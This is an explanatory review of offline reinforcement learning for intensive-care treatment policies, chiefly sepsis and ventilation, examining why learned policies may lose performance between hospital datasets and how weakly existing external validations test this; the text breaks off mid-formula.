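# Why offline reinforcement learning policies lose performance between hospital datasets

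## Learning a treatment policy from hospital records, and what differs at another hospital

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that derives a rule for making decisions, called a policy, from a fixed archive of past decisions and their results. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes what follows and adjusts. Medical researchers cannot let a half-trained program try out drug doses on critically ill patients, so they start from records of treatments that doctors have already given. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an archive may be the only workable starting point for such decisions. The resulting policy maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment.

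Zhao (2026) observes in a review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, that critical care studies commonly use one or two databases. A policy that suits the hospital whose records it was learned from (the source hospital) may do worse at another (the target hospital) because the patients, record-keeping and treatment habits differ. How this can happen depends on what goes into a policy. Researchers have most often studied policies for treating sepsis.

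### A hospital stay as a sequence of decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, vasopressors, drugs that raise it. *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (Komorowski, 2019) gives the usual definition of septic shock, the severe form, as needing vasopressors to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above despite adequate fluid, with blood lactate of at least 2 mmol/L. It remains uncertain how much fluid to give and when to turn to vasopressors, so doctors make different choices, and a program can learn from those differences.

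To build the AI Clinician, a sepsis model, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours around the estimated onset of sepsis, or at most 18 blocks per patient. For each block they extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values, earlier illnesses and treatments received. A clustering algorithm then grouped blocks with similar values, and each group became one state. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* follows the AI Clinician's design for comparability and uses 750 such groups, plus two end states for survival and death.

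The treatment in each block consists of the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues sorted each into five levels, giving 25 combinations. The fluid levels are none, 1–50, 50–180, 180–530 and more than 530 mL per four hours. The vasopressor levels are none, up to 0.08, 0.08–0.22, 0.22–0.45 and more than 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The model assigns a reward of +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and a penalty of −100 if the patient has died.

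Researchers choose how to define the actions and rewards from which a policy is learned. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses three levels for each of two drugs, giving nine combinations. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* describes intermediate rewards that are positive when the patient improves and negative when the patient deteriorates. Because these choices vary, two teams can learn different policies from the same patients, even without a change of hospital.

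### The Markov decision process, value and Q-learning

This construction is called a Markov decision process. Levine and colleagues define it by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions (here, treatments), the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after treatment a in state s, a distribution d₀ of starting states, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and treatment. This is a strong assumption in intensive care, where a patient whose blood pressure is falling through 60 mmHg can be assigned the same state as one whose pressure is recovering through it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that including the whole history in the state would restore the Markov property, but the state may then be too large to use.

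A hospital record also captures only part of a patient's condition. Lactate is always present in the blood, for example, but the record has a value only when someone ordered a test. A partially observed Markov decision process accounts for this with an emission function, E(o | s), which gives the probability of each record o given the true condition s. Most sepsis models omit this function and treat the record as the true condition.

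The behavior policy is the pattern of treatment that clinicians actually followed in a dataset. It is a set of frequencies, pooled over many doctors: of all the blocks in a given state, so many per cent went with no vasopressor, so many with a low dose, and so on. The value of any policy, whether the clinicians' or a learned one, is the total reward to expect from following it:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …, starting from state s.

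Gazi and colleagues describe the discount factor γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* sets γ to 0.7 for its sepsis task to emphasize short-term effects, so its horizon is about 3.3 steps. At the start of the stay, a reward arriving in the eighteenth block would be discounted to 0.2% of its full value, compared with 84% if γ were 0.99.

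To choose among treatments, an algorithm needs a value for each of them. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward of giving treatment a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, one standard method, goes through the recorded steps and corrects its estimate at each one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a small learning rate, and the maximum runs over all treatments a′ available in the next state s′. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the highest estimated value from the next state. Repeated passes carry the final reward backwards, from the last block of a stay to the first. The policy then picks the treatment with the highest Q in each state. In a related approach, Komorowski and colleagues first estimated the transition probabilities from the records and then solved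 the process by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In both approaches, the maximum includes treatments that doctors seldom or never gave in that state, and the estimated values of those treatments can be far too high.

### The main datasets

Four public archives of intensive care records recur in this work. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) and *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describe two generations of data from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes records from American hospitals that subscribe to a remote-monitoring service run by Philips. *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets* (Sauer, Dam and colleagues,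 2022) compares MIMIC-IV and eICU with two European archives, of which AmsterdamUMCdb is more relevant here.

| Dataset | Place | Period | Size | Type of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One teaching hospital, Boston | 2001–2012 | 53,423 adult intensive care stays | Medical, surgical, cardiac and trauma units |
| MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | The same hospital | 2008–2022 | 94,458 intensive care stays | Half medical patients, in an earlier version |
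| eICU-CRD | 208 hospitals across the United States | 2014–2015 | 200,859 unit stays | Remotely monitored units, some in community hospitals; 73% medical |
| AmsterdamUMCdb, version 1.02 | One academic hospital, Amsterdam | 2003–2016 | 23,106 admissions | 49% surgical; the most invasive treatment of the four |

A much larger Amsterdam release is coming, with 78,000 admissions between 2003 and 2023 from three record systems (Elbers 2026, *How to reuse data*). The AI Clinician's test data came from a fifth source, the eICU Research Institute archive (eRI), which Pollard and colleagues sampled to create eICU-CRD. Both Philips collections are independent of MIMIC-III because the Boston hospital does not take part in the Philips program.

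MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and both cover the years 2008 to 2012. A policy trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV is therefore tested on later records from the same hospital, possibly including some of the same patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) uses the term "external validation" for a test on MIMIC-IV without retraining. Such a test crosses between hospitals only if the training records came from a different hospital.

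### What can change between two hospitals

"Distribution shift between hospitals" covers several distinct changes, and the decision process helps to separate them. Under a policy π, the probability of a patient's whole course, true conditions and records included, is a product:

d₀(s₀) × E(o₀ | s₀) π(a₀ | o₀) T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × E(o₁ | s₁) π(a₁ | o₁) T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

At another hospital, the policy π is the same, but d₀, E, T and the reward that researchers assign to the course may differ.

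Differences in starting states are the easiest to see. Komorowski and colleagues compared sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, which comes from Boston, with those in eRI, using nearly the same definition of sepsis for both. Sepsis or pneumonia was the primary diagnosis for 34.1% of patients in MIMIC-III and 52.3% in eRI, while cardiovascular disease was the primary diagnosis for 30.8% and 14.2%, respectively. Congestive heart failure, which affects how much fluid a patient can tolerate, was present in 30.5% of patients in MIMIC-III and 19.0% in eRI.

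Transitions differ when the same treatment in the same state leads to different results. The cause may be biological, or it may be care that the model doesn't include. For example, if one hospital starts antibiotics an hour earlier, more of its patients will improve after any given dose of fluid. Summary tables are not enough to show whether transitions differ. Hospital mortality was 11.3% in MIMIC-III and 16.4% in eRI, although the eRI patients began with less organ failure (a mean SOFA score of 6.4, against 7.2 in MIMIC-III). They were slightly sicker on another severity score, OASIS. The higher mortality in eRI could reflect different transitions, or differences between the patients that neither score captures.

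The emission function changes with equipment and routine. Sauer and colleagues found about 17 heart-rate values an hour in AmsterdamUMCdb and about one an hour in MIMIC-IV. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports that AmsterdamUMCdb lacked two clotting measures, carbon dioxide and a score of earlier illnesses, all of which the original MIMIC-IV analysis had used. The datasets also show treatments only as they were recorded. In eICU-CRD, one table holds medication orders, which staff usually but not always carried out, and only 152 of the 208 hospitals have any entries in the table of drug infusions. Even within MIMIC-III, a change of software left fluid intake, which is half of the treatment decision in sepsis, in two formats. These differed so much that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues kept them in separate tables.

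Behavior policies appear to differ widely. In the comparison by Sauer and colleagues, 69% of patients in AmsterdamUMCdb received vasopressors and 83% received mechanical ventilation, compared with 12% and 21% in eICU-CRD. These figures overstate the difference in how clinicians treat similar patients, because the Amsterdam patients were sicker and more often surgical, and incomplete infusion records may have lowered the vasopressor figure for eICU-CRD. Among sepsis patients, vasopressor use differed only modestly between MIMIC-III (35.3%) and eRI (30.2%).

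Unlike the rest, the behavior policy does not appear in the product above. If a learned policy fully replaced the local doctors' choices of fluid and vasopressor, the doctors' former habits with those two drugs would not directly affect the policy's true value. But habits at the source hospital determined which treatments the algorithm could compare, and those at the target hospital determine how well its records can test the policy. Everything else local clinicians do, from ventilation to nursing, is part of the transitions.

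Datasets can also record different outcomes, and this alone can reverse a comparison. Komorowski and colleagues used death within 90 days in MIMIC-III, but eRI had only death in hospital. Suppose that every survivor counts +100 and every death −100, without discounting. The MIMIC-III patients, 18.9% of whom died within 90 days, then average 62. The eRI patients average 67 based on hospital deaths, so they seem to have done better. Counting only hospital deaths in both datasets, however, gives the MIMIC-III patients the higher average, 77.

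### The shift inside a single dataset

In writing on offline reinforcement learning, "distributional shift" usually refers to a problem that can arise within a single hospital's data. Levine and colleagues use it for the mismatch between the behavior policy, which produced the data, and the learned policy, which is supposed to act differently. In eRI, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with the 30% that the AI Clinician would have recommended. Patients treated that way would pass through states, and combinations of state and dose, that appear less often in the records or not at all. Coverage is how well a dataset contains the states and treatments that a policy would lead to.

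This mismatch would exist at the source hospital even if nothing there changed. Moving to another hospital adds differences in patients, records and transitions. Zhao concludes that testing a prediction model only requires checking that it stays accurate on a new population, while a policy must also be shown to work in the states that arise once its recommendations change treatment. The further the policy departs from past practice, the more of these states are untested.

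### Three meanings of "degrade"

A claim that a policy degrades at a new hospital can mean three things. The policy's true value may fall, so that patients treated by it there would fare worse than those treated by it at the source hospital. Its estimated value may fall. Or its advantage over the local clinicians, defined as its value minus the value of the behavior policy at the same hospital, may shrink.

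A policy's true value and its advantage over clinicians can move in opposite directions between hospitals. In a hypothetical example, a policy is worth 70 at the source hospital, where clinicians achieve 60. At a target hospital with sicker patients, the policy is worth 62 and clinicians achieve 45, so its value has fallen by 8 while its advantage has grown from 10 to 17. At a third hospital, with healthier patients and excellent doctors, the policy and the clinicians might both achieve 80, so adopting the policy would bring no improvement even though its value is highest there.

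Nobody has observed the policy in use, so its value has to be estimated, which is a further source of disagreement. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under the behavior policy to estimate what would have happened under a different one. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. Other methods fit a model of the transitions and compute the value from that. If clinicians at the target hospital rarely treat as the policy would, a few patients receive most of the weight, and the estimate may rise or fall by chance. If sicker patients received more vasopressor for reasons that nobody recorded, the estimate is confounded, perhaps to a different degree at each hospital. Switching from 90-day deaths to hospital deaths also changes the estimate, even when care is the same. The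 switch has less effect on the policy's estimated advantage over clinicians, because the clinicians' value changes in the same direction.

Zhao warns that a high score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care. The same caution applies to treating a low score as evidence of harm. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a policy needs to know how much better or worse its patients would do under the policy than under its current doctors. Retrospective studies can only estimate this difference, because the policy treated none of the patients in their records.

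## What happened when learned policies were tested on other hospitals' records

Five studies from 2018 to 2025 took a policy learned from one set of intensive care records and tested it on records from other hospitals. All five reported that the policy did better than clinicians, and none reported a loss of performance. These results are the most direct evidence on whether policies lose performance between hospitals, but they are weak evidence because most of the tests could have missed a large loss.

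An external test in this sense leaves the policy unchanged, but some papers use the term more loosely. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* reports an external validation on 4,404 patients in AmsterdamUMCdb. The researchers kept only the reward model, a learned formula that scores a patient's course, from the American data and trained new policies on the Amsterdam records. This tests whether a definition of success carries over to another hospital, but not whether a policy does.

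### Sepsis policies from 2018 to 2024

Komorowski and colleagues set the pattern for these tests with the AI Clinician. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), they estimated the transitions from 80% of the MIMIC-III data, validated candidate models on the other 20%, and kept eRI for a final test of the model they selected. This final test matters because the best of many candidates owes its score partly to luck, and they had not used eRI to choose it. The policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians, and mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses it recommended.

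Another possible explanation for the mortality pattern is that doctors raise the vasopressor dose when a patient is failing, so patients far above any moderate recommendation will tend to be the sickest ones. The values are also hard to compare between datasets because the recorded outcome differs. The test supports the claim that the policy looked better than the clinicians in both places, but it can't show whether the policy's advantage shrank.

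In *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*, Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020) trained a sepsis policy on US records from MIMIC and tested it on European records from AmsterdamUMCdb. They used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q directly from a patient's variables instead of sorting patients into groups. The policy scored higher than the physicians in off-policy evaluation on both datasets, even though the patients and their treatment differed markedly between the two. It recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than the physicians gave.

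Here too, the policy could have come out ahead at both hospitals but by much less at the second. Roggeveen's team also checked the policy without relying on estimated outcomes. They examined what it recommended in different phases of sepsis and found that it started treatment adequately and adjusted the intensity to the severity of illness. This kind of inspection could reveal absurd recommendations at a new hospital, but it would be less likely to catch a dose that is slightly wrong for the local patients.

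In *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024), Choi, Oh and colleagues trained on 16,744 MIMIC-III admissions, held back 4,183 for testing, and used 14,875 eICU patients as the external test. The policy used 47 variables and, like the AI Clinician, chose among 25 dose combinations. They trained 500 versions, picked the one with the highest estimated survival on the held-back MIMIC-III patients, and tested only that version on the eICU patients.

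The estimator averaged the survival of patients whose doctors happened to give the dose that the policy suggested, and compared this with the survival of all sepsis patients in the dataset. The headline gain in MIMIC-III was 10.03 percentage points, the score of the best of 500 trained models. The headline gain in eICU was 9.81 points, the highest of 2,000 evaluations of that model, each on a random half of the eICU patients. On average, the model's estimated survival in eICU was 87.18%, against 80.17% for all patients, a gain of 7.0 points, so the similar headline gains don't show that the policy lost almost nothing between datasets.

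For the version tested on eICU, the gain fell from 10.0 points on MIMIC-III to 7.0. Some of that drop is probably an artifact of choosing the highest-scoring of 500 models, since its score would be expected to fall on any new data. The average gain of all 500 models on MIMIC-III was 7.9 points, less than one point above the eICU result. A difference in outcome measures may also explain some of the drop, because eICU has no record of deaths within 90 days. The published results are therefore consistent with either a negligible loss or a loss of nearly a third of the policy's apparent benefit.

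Choi and colleagues also report a t statistic of 416 for the eICU gain. They calculated it as if the 2,000 evaluations were independent, but all of them draw on the same patients. With 500 evaluations the statistic would have been about half as large, and running more evaluations would have increased it without adding any patients.

Another problem is that the policy mostly matched physicians' vasopressor decisions for patients who were getting little or none. It agreed with physicians in 67% of the cases where they gave the lowest vasopressor level, which made up 84% of all treatments in MIMIC-III, and in about 20% of cases at the other levels, so roughly 19 out of 20 agreements were at the lowest level. Patients at that level are usually less sick and would survive more often than average at either hospital, whether or not the policy's other recommendations were any good.

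### A ventilation policy that moved from Boston to 208 hospitals

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm to dynamically optimize mechanical ventilation*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to breathing machines. Their policy, VentAI, sets three things every four hours: the volume of each breath relative to ideal body weight, the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out, and the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air. Each has seven levels, so there are 343 combinations. They trained the policy by Q-learning on 11,943 ventilation episodes from MIMIC-III and tested it on 25,086 from eICU. As in the AI Clinician, the reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, and they estimated the policy's value by weighted importance sampling (WIS).

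VentAI's estimated value was 83.3 in MIMIC-III and 84.1 in eICU, while the MIMIC-III clinicians' was 51.1. Knowing whether VentAI kept its advantage would require the same estimate for the eICU clinicians, and there are signs that they were harder to beat. Their average breath volume was 7.5 mL/kg, compared with 8.3 in MIMIC-III. VentAI differed most from the MIMIC-III clinicians in choosing volumes of 5–7.5 mL/kg about three times as often, so the eICU clinicians were already somewhat closer to its policy. The eICU records are also newer, and Peine and colleagues expected a smaller benefit in newer data because more doctors follow modern guidelines.

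A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Hospital mortality among the eICU patients was 13.2%, so their average undiscounted reward was 73.6, which gives VentAI a lead of 10.5 rather than 33. In MIMIC-III, 90-day mortality was 15.8%, so the clinicians' average was 68.4 and VentAI's lead was 14.9. Both leads are underestimates to the extent that discounting would lower the clinicians' averages, and the mortality measure again differs between the datasets. Still, they suggest that VentAI's advantage was smaller in eICU than in MIMIC-III, whereas the published comparison suggests it was stable.

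The paper also gives a second set of values for MIMIC-III, including 91.98 on the test data for the "best dynamically chosen" ventilation regime. It uses the same phrase for the 84.1 in eICU. If the two numbers are comparable, the policy's estimated value was about 8 lower in eICU.

### OVISS: a vasopressin rule tested at 227 hospitals

The most recent of the five tests, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), studied only when to start vasopressin, a narrower decision than the earlier sepsis policies made. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low, but trials have not settled when to add it. OVISS looked for a rule for deciding every hour, for up to 120 hours after the onset of shock, whether to start the drug.

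The researchers learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospitals. The state included 14 variables that changed from hour to hour, and the reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. They then evaluated the rule on 628 other UCSF patients and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere, using records from MIMIC-IV, eICU-CRD and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a health system in Pennsylvania. Death in hospital was the main outcome throughout, so this evaluation avoided one problem that affected the earlier tests.

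| | UCSF, for learning | MIMIC-IV | eICU-CRD | UPMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,608 | 3,056 | 910 | 6,251 |
| Hospitals | 5 | 1 | 208 | 18 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at onset of shock (µg/kg/min) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Median lactate at onset (mmol/L) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| On a ventilator at onset | 19% | 1% | 8% | 57% |
| Received vasopressin from clinicians | 25% | 48% | 20% | 24% |
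| Median norepinephrine dose when clinicians added vasopressin (µg/kg/min) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Died in hospital | 44% | 38% | 28% | 43% |

OVISS is a demanding test in one respect, because its cohorts differ greatly. Clinicians in Pittsburgh added vasopressin when patients were on about four times as much norepinephrine as in California. Some of the other differences are suspicious. At UPMC, 57% of patients were on a ventilator, compared with 1% in MIMIC-IV, even though all of them met the same criteria for septic shock. Recording practices probably account for part of this gap. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a critique that uses OVISS as its worked example, argues that septic shock cannot be reliably identified under those criteria in MIMIC-IV and eICU-CRD.

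The count of 227 hospitals can also mislead, because 208 of them belong to eICU-CRD, which supplied only 910 patients, an average of fewer than five per hospital. UPMC supplied 61% of the external patients, and the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV supplied another 30%. The results would not have revealed a failure at one of the smaller hospitals.

The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of the external patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting the drug earlier, at a median of 4 hours after onset instead of 5, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37 µg/kg/min. In MIMIC-IV, however, the recommended start was an hour later than the clinicians'. The share of patients recommended vasopressin hardly varied between the three external datasets (87% to 89%), although the share given it by clinicians ranged from 20% to 48%. The rule therefore behaved consistently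 at new hospitals, but this doesn't show that its recommendations were right.

Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated the rule's value with weighted importance sampling, which can mislead when few patients received care resembling the policy. The rule's estimated advantage over clinicians was 31 units of reward in the external data (95% confidence interval 15 to 52) and 15 units in the 628 held-back patients from its own hospitals (−48 to 129). These estimates don't show that the rule did better in the external data, because the interval for its own hospitals contains the entire external interval and is also compatible with no benefit or considerable harm.

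Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour.

A second analysis tested whether patients fared better in the hours when their care agreed with the rule. It weighted patients to account for recorded differences in who received which treatment. The adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91), where a value below 1 means fewer deaths with agreement. Agreement was also associated with much lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (0.47), but not of needing a ventilator (1.00).

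### How firm the OVISS result is

All of this depends on the records containing whatever influenced both treatment and survival. The researchers measured their exposure to unrecorded influences with an E-value, the minimum strength that such an influence would need to explain the association away. Death is common in these patients, so the calculation takes the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio, √0.81 = 0.90, and inverts it to get 1.11. Then:

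E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A factor missing from the model could account for the whole result if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and death by a ratio of 1.46 each. By the same formula, ratios of about 1.27 would be enough for the confidence interval to include no effect. Neither ratio is large for septic shock. Murray and colleagues list several candidates, including antibiotics, culture results and control of the source of infection.

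Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two comparisons in which vasopressin timing should show no real effect. One replaced the outcome with whether death fell in an odd or an even time block, and the other replaced the rule with vasopressin for everyone two hours after onset. Neither association was significant, but the intervals, 0.94 to 1.44 and 0.94 to 1.30, are wide enough to include a bias as large as the reported benefit, which is 1.23 when expressed in the same direction.

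Several changes to the analysis weakened the association with mortality:

- Adding characteristics of the hospital and the intensive care unit gave an odds ratio of 0.87 at UPMC (0.75 to 1.01). The estimate is similar, but the interval now includes no effect.
- Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 hours to 20, gave 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The WIS results stayed similar.
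- Using two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks removed statistical significance.
- Giving every part of the reward equal weight also removed it.

Moving to a new hospital could plausibly introduce some of these changes. For example, a hospital that records vital signs every two hours is in effect using the longer block. The result for hospital characteristics is the most relevant to transfer, because it leaves open whether agreement with the rule is partly a sign that a unit gives better care in general.

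Murray and colleagues raise another objection to the reward. They report a penalty of 20 for death and a bonus of 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, and point out that small bonuses can add up over many hours until they outweigh the penalty. They propose repeating the analysis with a reward that prevents this. OVISS did test equal weighting, but that gives death even less weight, so the non-significant result does not answer the objection.

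Murray and colleagues also find the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison too easy to beat. These rules started vasopressin at a lactate above 4 mmol/L, at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 µg/kg/min, or after 12 hours of shock with low blood pressure, and all did worse than clinicians. Murray and colleagues suggest thresholds of 2 mmol/L, 0.25 µg/kg/min and 6 hours, which are closer to current guidance. If a rule using one of these thresholds did as well as the learned rule, a hospital could get the same benefit by adding the simple rule to its protocol, and much less could go wrong in transferring it from one hospital to another.

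Murray and colleagues advise caution because pooled randomized trials of vasopressin and related drugs showed a smaller benefit than reported in OVISS, with a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). In defense of OVISS, whether to give vasopressin is a different question from when to give it. One earlier trial found signs of more benefit in less severe shock, but the evidence that the benefit differed by severity was weak (P = 0.10).

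A trial of when to start vasopressin would be more informative. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes such a trial, called VASSPR, at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. It compares adding vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with waiting until they reach 0.4. The OVISS rule's median of 0.20 and the clinicians' median of 0.37 both fall between those thresholds. The trial can show whether earlier vasopressin saves lives at those hospitals, but it does not test the learned rule.

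### Prediction models do lose accuracy in these databases

Models that only predict a patient's course have a longer record of external testing than treatment policies. A systematic review of machine learning models for deterioration in intensive care found 572 studies up to 2023, of which 84 (14.7%) included an external validation. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC fell by 0.037 on average on external data, so the models misranked about four more pairs of patients in every hundred. MIMIC and eICU accounted for 83.3% of the validated studies, and these are largely the same archives in which treatment policies appear to lose no performance.

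Individual results varied widely around the averages. In an earlier edition of the review, which covered 39 validated studies, AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 38.6% of cases. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that one favorable external validation is never enough, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time.

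Researchers can measure such losses in a prediction model by comparing its predictions with whether each patient in the new dataset deteriorated. For a treatment policy, the records contain only the outcome of the treatment the doctor chose, so the policy's result is missing whenever it would have chosen differently.

Learned policies probably share the problem that affects predictions from the same variables, since a Q-value is itself a prediction of the reward that follows a treatment. But the fall of 0.037 does not convert into a loss of survival. If a model overestimates every treatment's value by the same amount at a new hospital, it still ranks the same treatment first and the patients lose nothing. A small error can matter, however, if two treatments have similar estimated values and the error ranks the wrong one first. The prediction studies therefore don't show how much policies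 would degrade or whether many decisions would change.

### What size of loss the tests could have shown

To detect a loss of advantage, a test must measure the policy's advantage over local clinicians at both the source and target hospitals, using the same outcome and with enough precision to distinguish the two advantages. None of the five tests fully meets these requirements.

| Test | Source and target | Result at source | Result at target | Main obstacle to comparing them |
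|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | MIMIC-III to eRI | Above clinicians | Above clinicians | Deaths within 90 days became deaths in hospital |
| Roggeveen and colleagues | MIMIC to AmsterdamUMCdb | Above clinicians | Above clinicians | A win at both sites can hide a smaller lead |
| Peine and colleagues | MIMIC-III to eICU | Value of 83.3 or 91.98 | Value of 84.1 | Clinicians' value comes from the source |
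| Choi and colleagues | MIMIC-III to eICU | 10.0 points above average survival | 7.0 points above | Best of 500 models at source; no adjustment for severity |
| Kalimouttou and colleagues | UCSF to three datasets | Lead of 15 (−48 to 129) | Lead of 31 (15 to 52) | Very imprecise at source |

OVISS comes closest, and its intervals allow a rough calculation. If they were symmetric, the standard errors would be about 45 at the source and 9 at the target, and the two estimates would have to differ by about 90 units of reward for the difference to be statistically significant. That is nearly three times the whole advantage found in the external data. The rule could have lost half or more of its benefit outside California without producing a statistically significant difference.

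*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, a newer paper, does point to a decline. In its MIMIC-IV test, it scored two sepsis policies with a counterfactual audit in which lower sensitivity is better. MedDT's score worsened to 0.10, while HCT-RL scored 0.01. The paper attributes the difference to MedDT's reliance on correlations in past treatment, which become less dependable as the data move away from the training set. That explanation is plausible. The scores show that two policies can respond differently to the same change of data, which a comparison with clinicians might not reveal, but they do not estimate how patients would fare.

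The wider literature is as one-sided as the five tests. *Does reinforcement learning improve outcomes for critically ill patients?* (2024), a systematic review of intensive care studies, covered 30 articles that built models and six that validated them. Every article reported that the algorithm outperformed clinicians, always on retrospective data. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in all of them, mainly because of how the policies were evaluated, and found no study in which the technology improved patients' outcomes. Since all of these evaluations favored the algorithm, a favorable result at another hospital is weak evidence that the policy would work there.

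Better tests would follow Zhao's proposal to test policies across differences in calendar time, staffing, clinical protocols, data-collection systems, hospital capacity and available treatments. The five tests changed several of these at once. Even if one of them had found a clear fall in performance, it would not have shown whether the cause was the hospital's patients, its records or its doctors' habits.

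## How errors on rarely seen states and treatments grow, and how cautious learning limits them

Extrapolation error is a mistake in the estimated value of a treatment in a given state, caused by having few or no examples of that combination in the data. It can harm a policy even at its source hospital, and moving the policy to another hospital can make the harm worse. The external tests could not isolate this error, so most of what researchers know about how it grows comes from mathematics and simulation.

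### Why rarely tried treatments can look best

Q-learning estimates the value of every treatment in a state and uses the largest as the state's value. Suppose that all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor have the same true value in some state, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and the same standard deviation. The largest estimate then exceeds the true value by an average of 1.97 standard deviations, because it is the one with the most favorable error. If the standard deviation is 10 points on the AI Clinician's scale of −100 to +100, the state looks about 20 points better than it is.

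In practice, the errors are largest for the treatments with the fewest records. Choi and colleagues had about 21,000 MIMIC-III sepsis admissions, which would supply at most 377,000 four-hour blocks. The lowest vasopressor level accounted for 84% of the treatments, which leaves at most about 60,000 blocks for the 20 treatment combinations that include more vasopressor. If those blocks were spread evenly over 750 states, each pairing of a state with one of these combinations would have about four.

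Suppose survival scores +100 and death scores −100. If 80% of patients in a state survive whichever dose they receive, every dose has a true value of 60. If only four patients received a particular dose, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all of them survived, which would give that dose an estimated value of 100. With five such doses, the chance that at least one has an estimate of 100 is 93%. The estimate for a common dose with 400 patients has a standard error of only 4 points, so it will almost never be that high.

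An overestimate that only changes the choice among equally good treatments is harmless, but the update also passes the error backward in time. The new estimate for a treatment is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), so an inflated value in the next state raises the estimated value of every earlier treatment that leads there, including bad ones. If each maximum adds a fresh overestimate b, the estimate for the first block of an 18-block stay is too high by γb + γ²b + … + γ¹⁷b. This sum is 15.5b when γ is 0.99 and 2.3b when γ is 0.7.

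The values in a table of averages can't exceed the highest reward in the data, but a neural network's estimates can, because the network extrapolates to cases outside the data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-network without any safeguard against such overestimates. For patients unlike those in the data, the network's average estimate for the starting state was above 1, the full reward for survival, while the averages from three methods that were more cautious stayed below 1.

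*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in offline learning for direct use, the program cannot try an overrated treatment and correct its estimate. *DeepEN* (2025), a paper on tube feeding in intensive care, warns that these uncorrected errors can lead to unsafe recommendations.

### States that are rare at one hospital and common at another

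*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) describes extrapolation error as a fresh error at each step plus the error at the states that follow. In the notation used here:

ε(s, a) = Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T_D(s′ | s, a)] × [r + γ V_D(s′)] + γ × (average ε at the next state)

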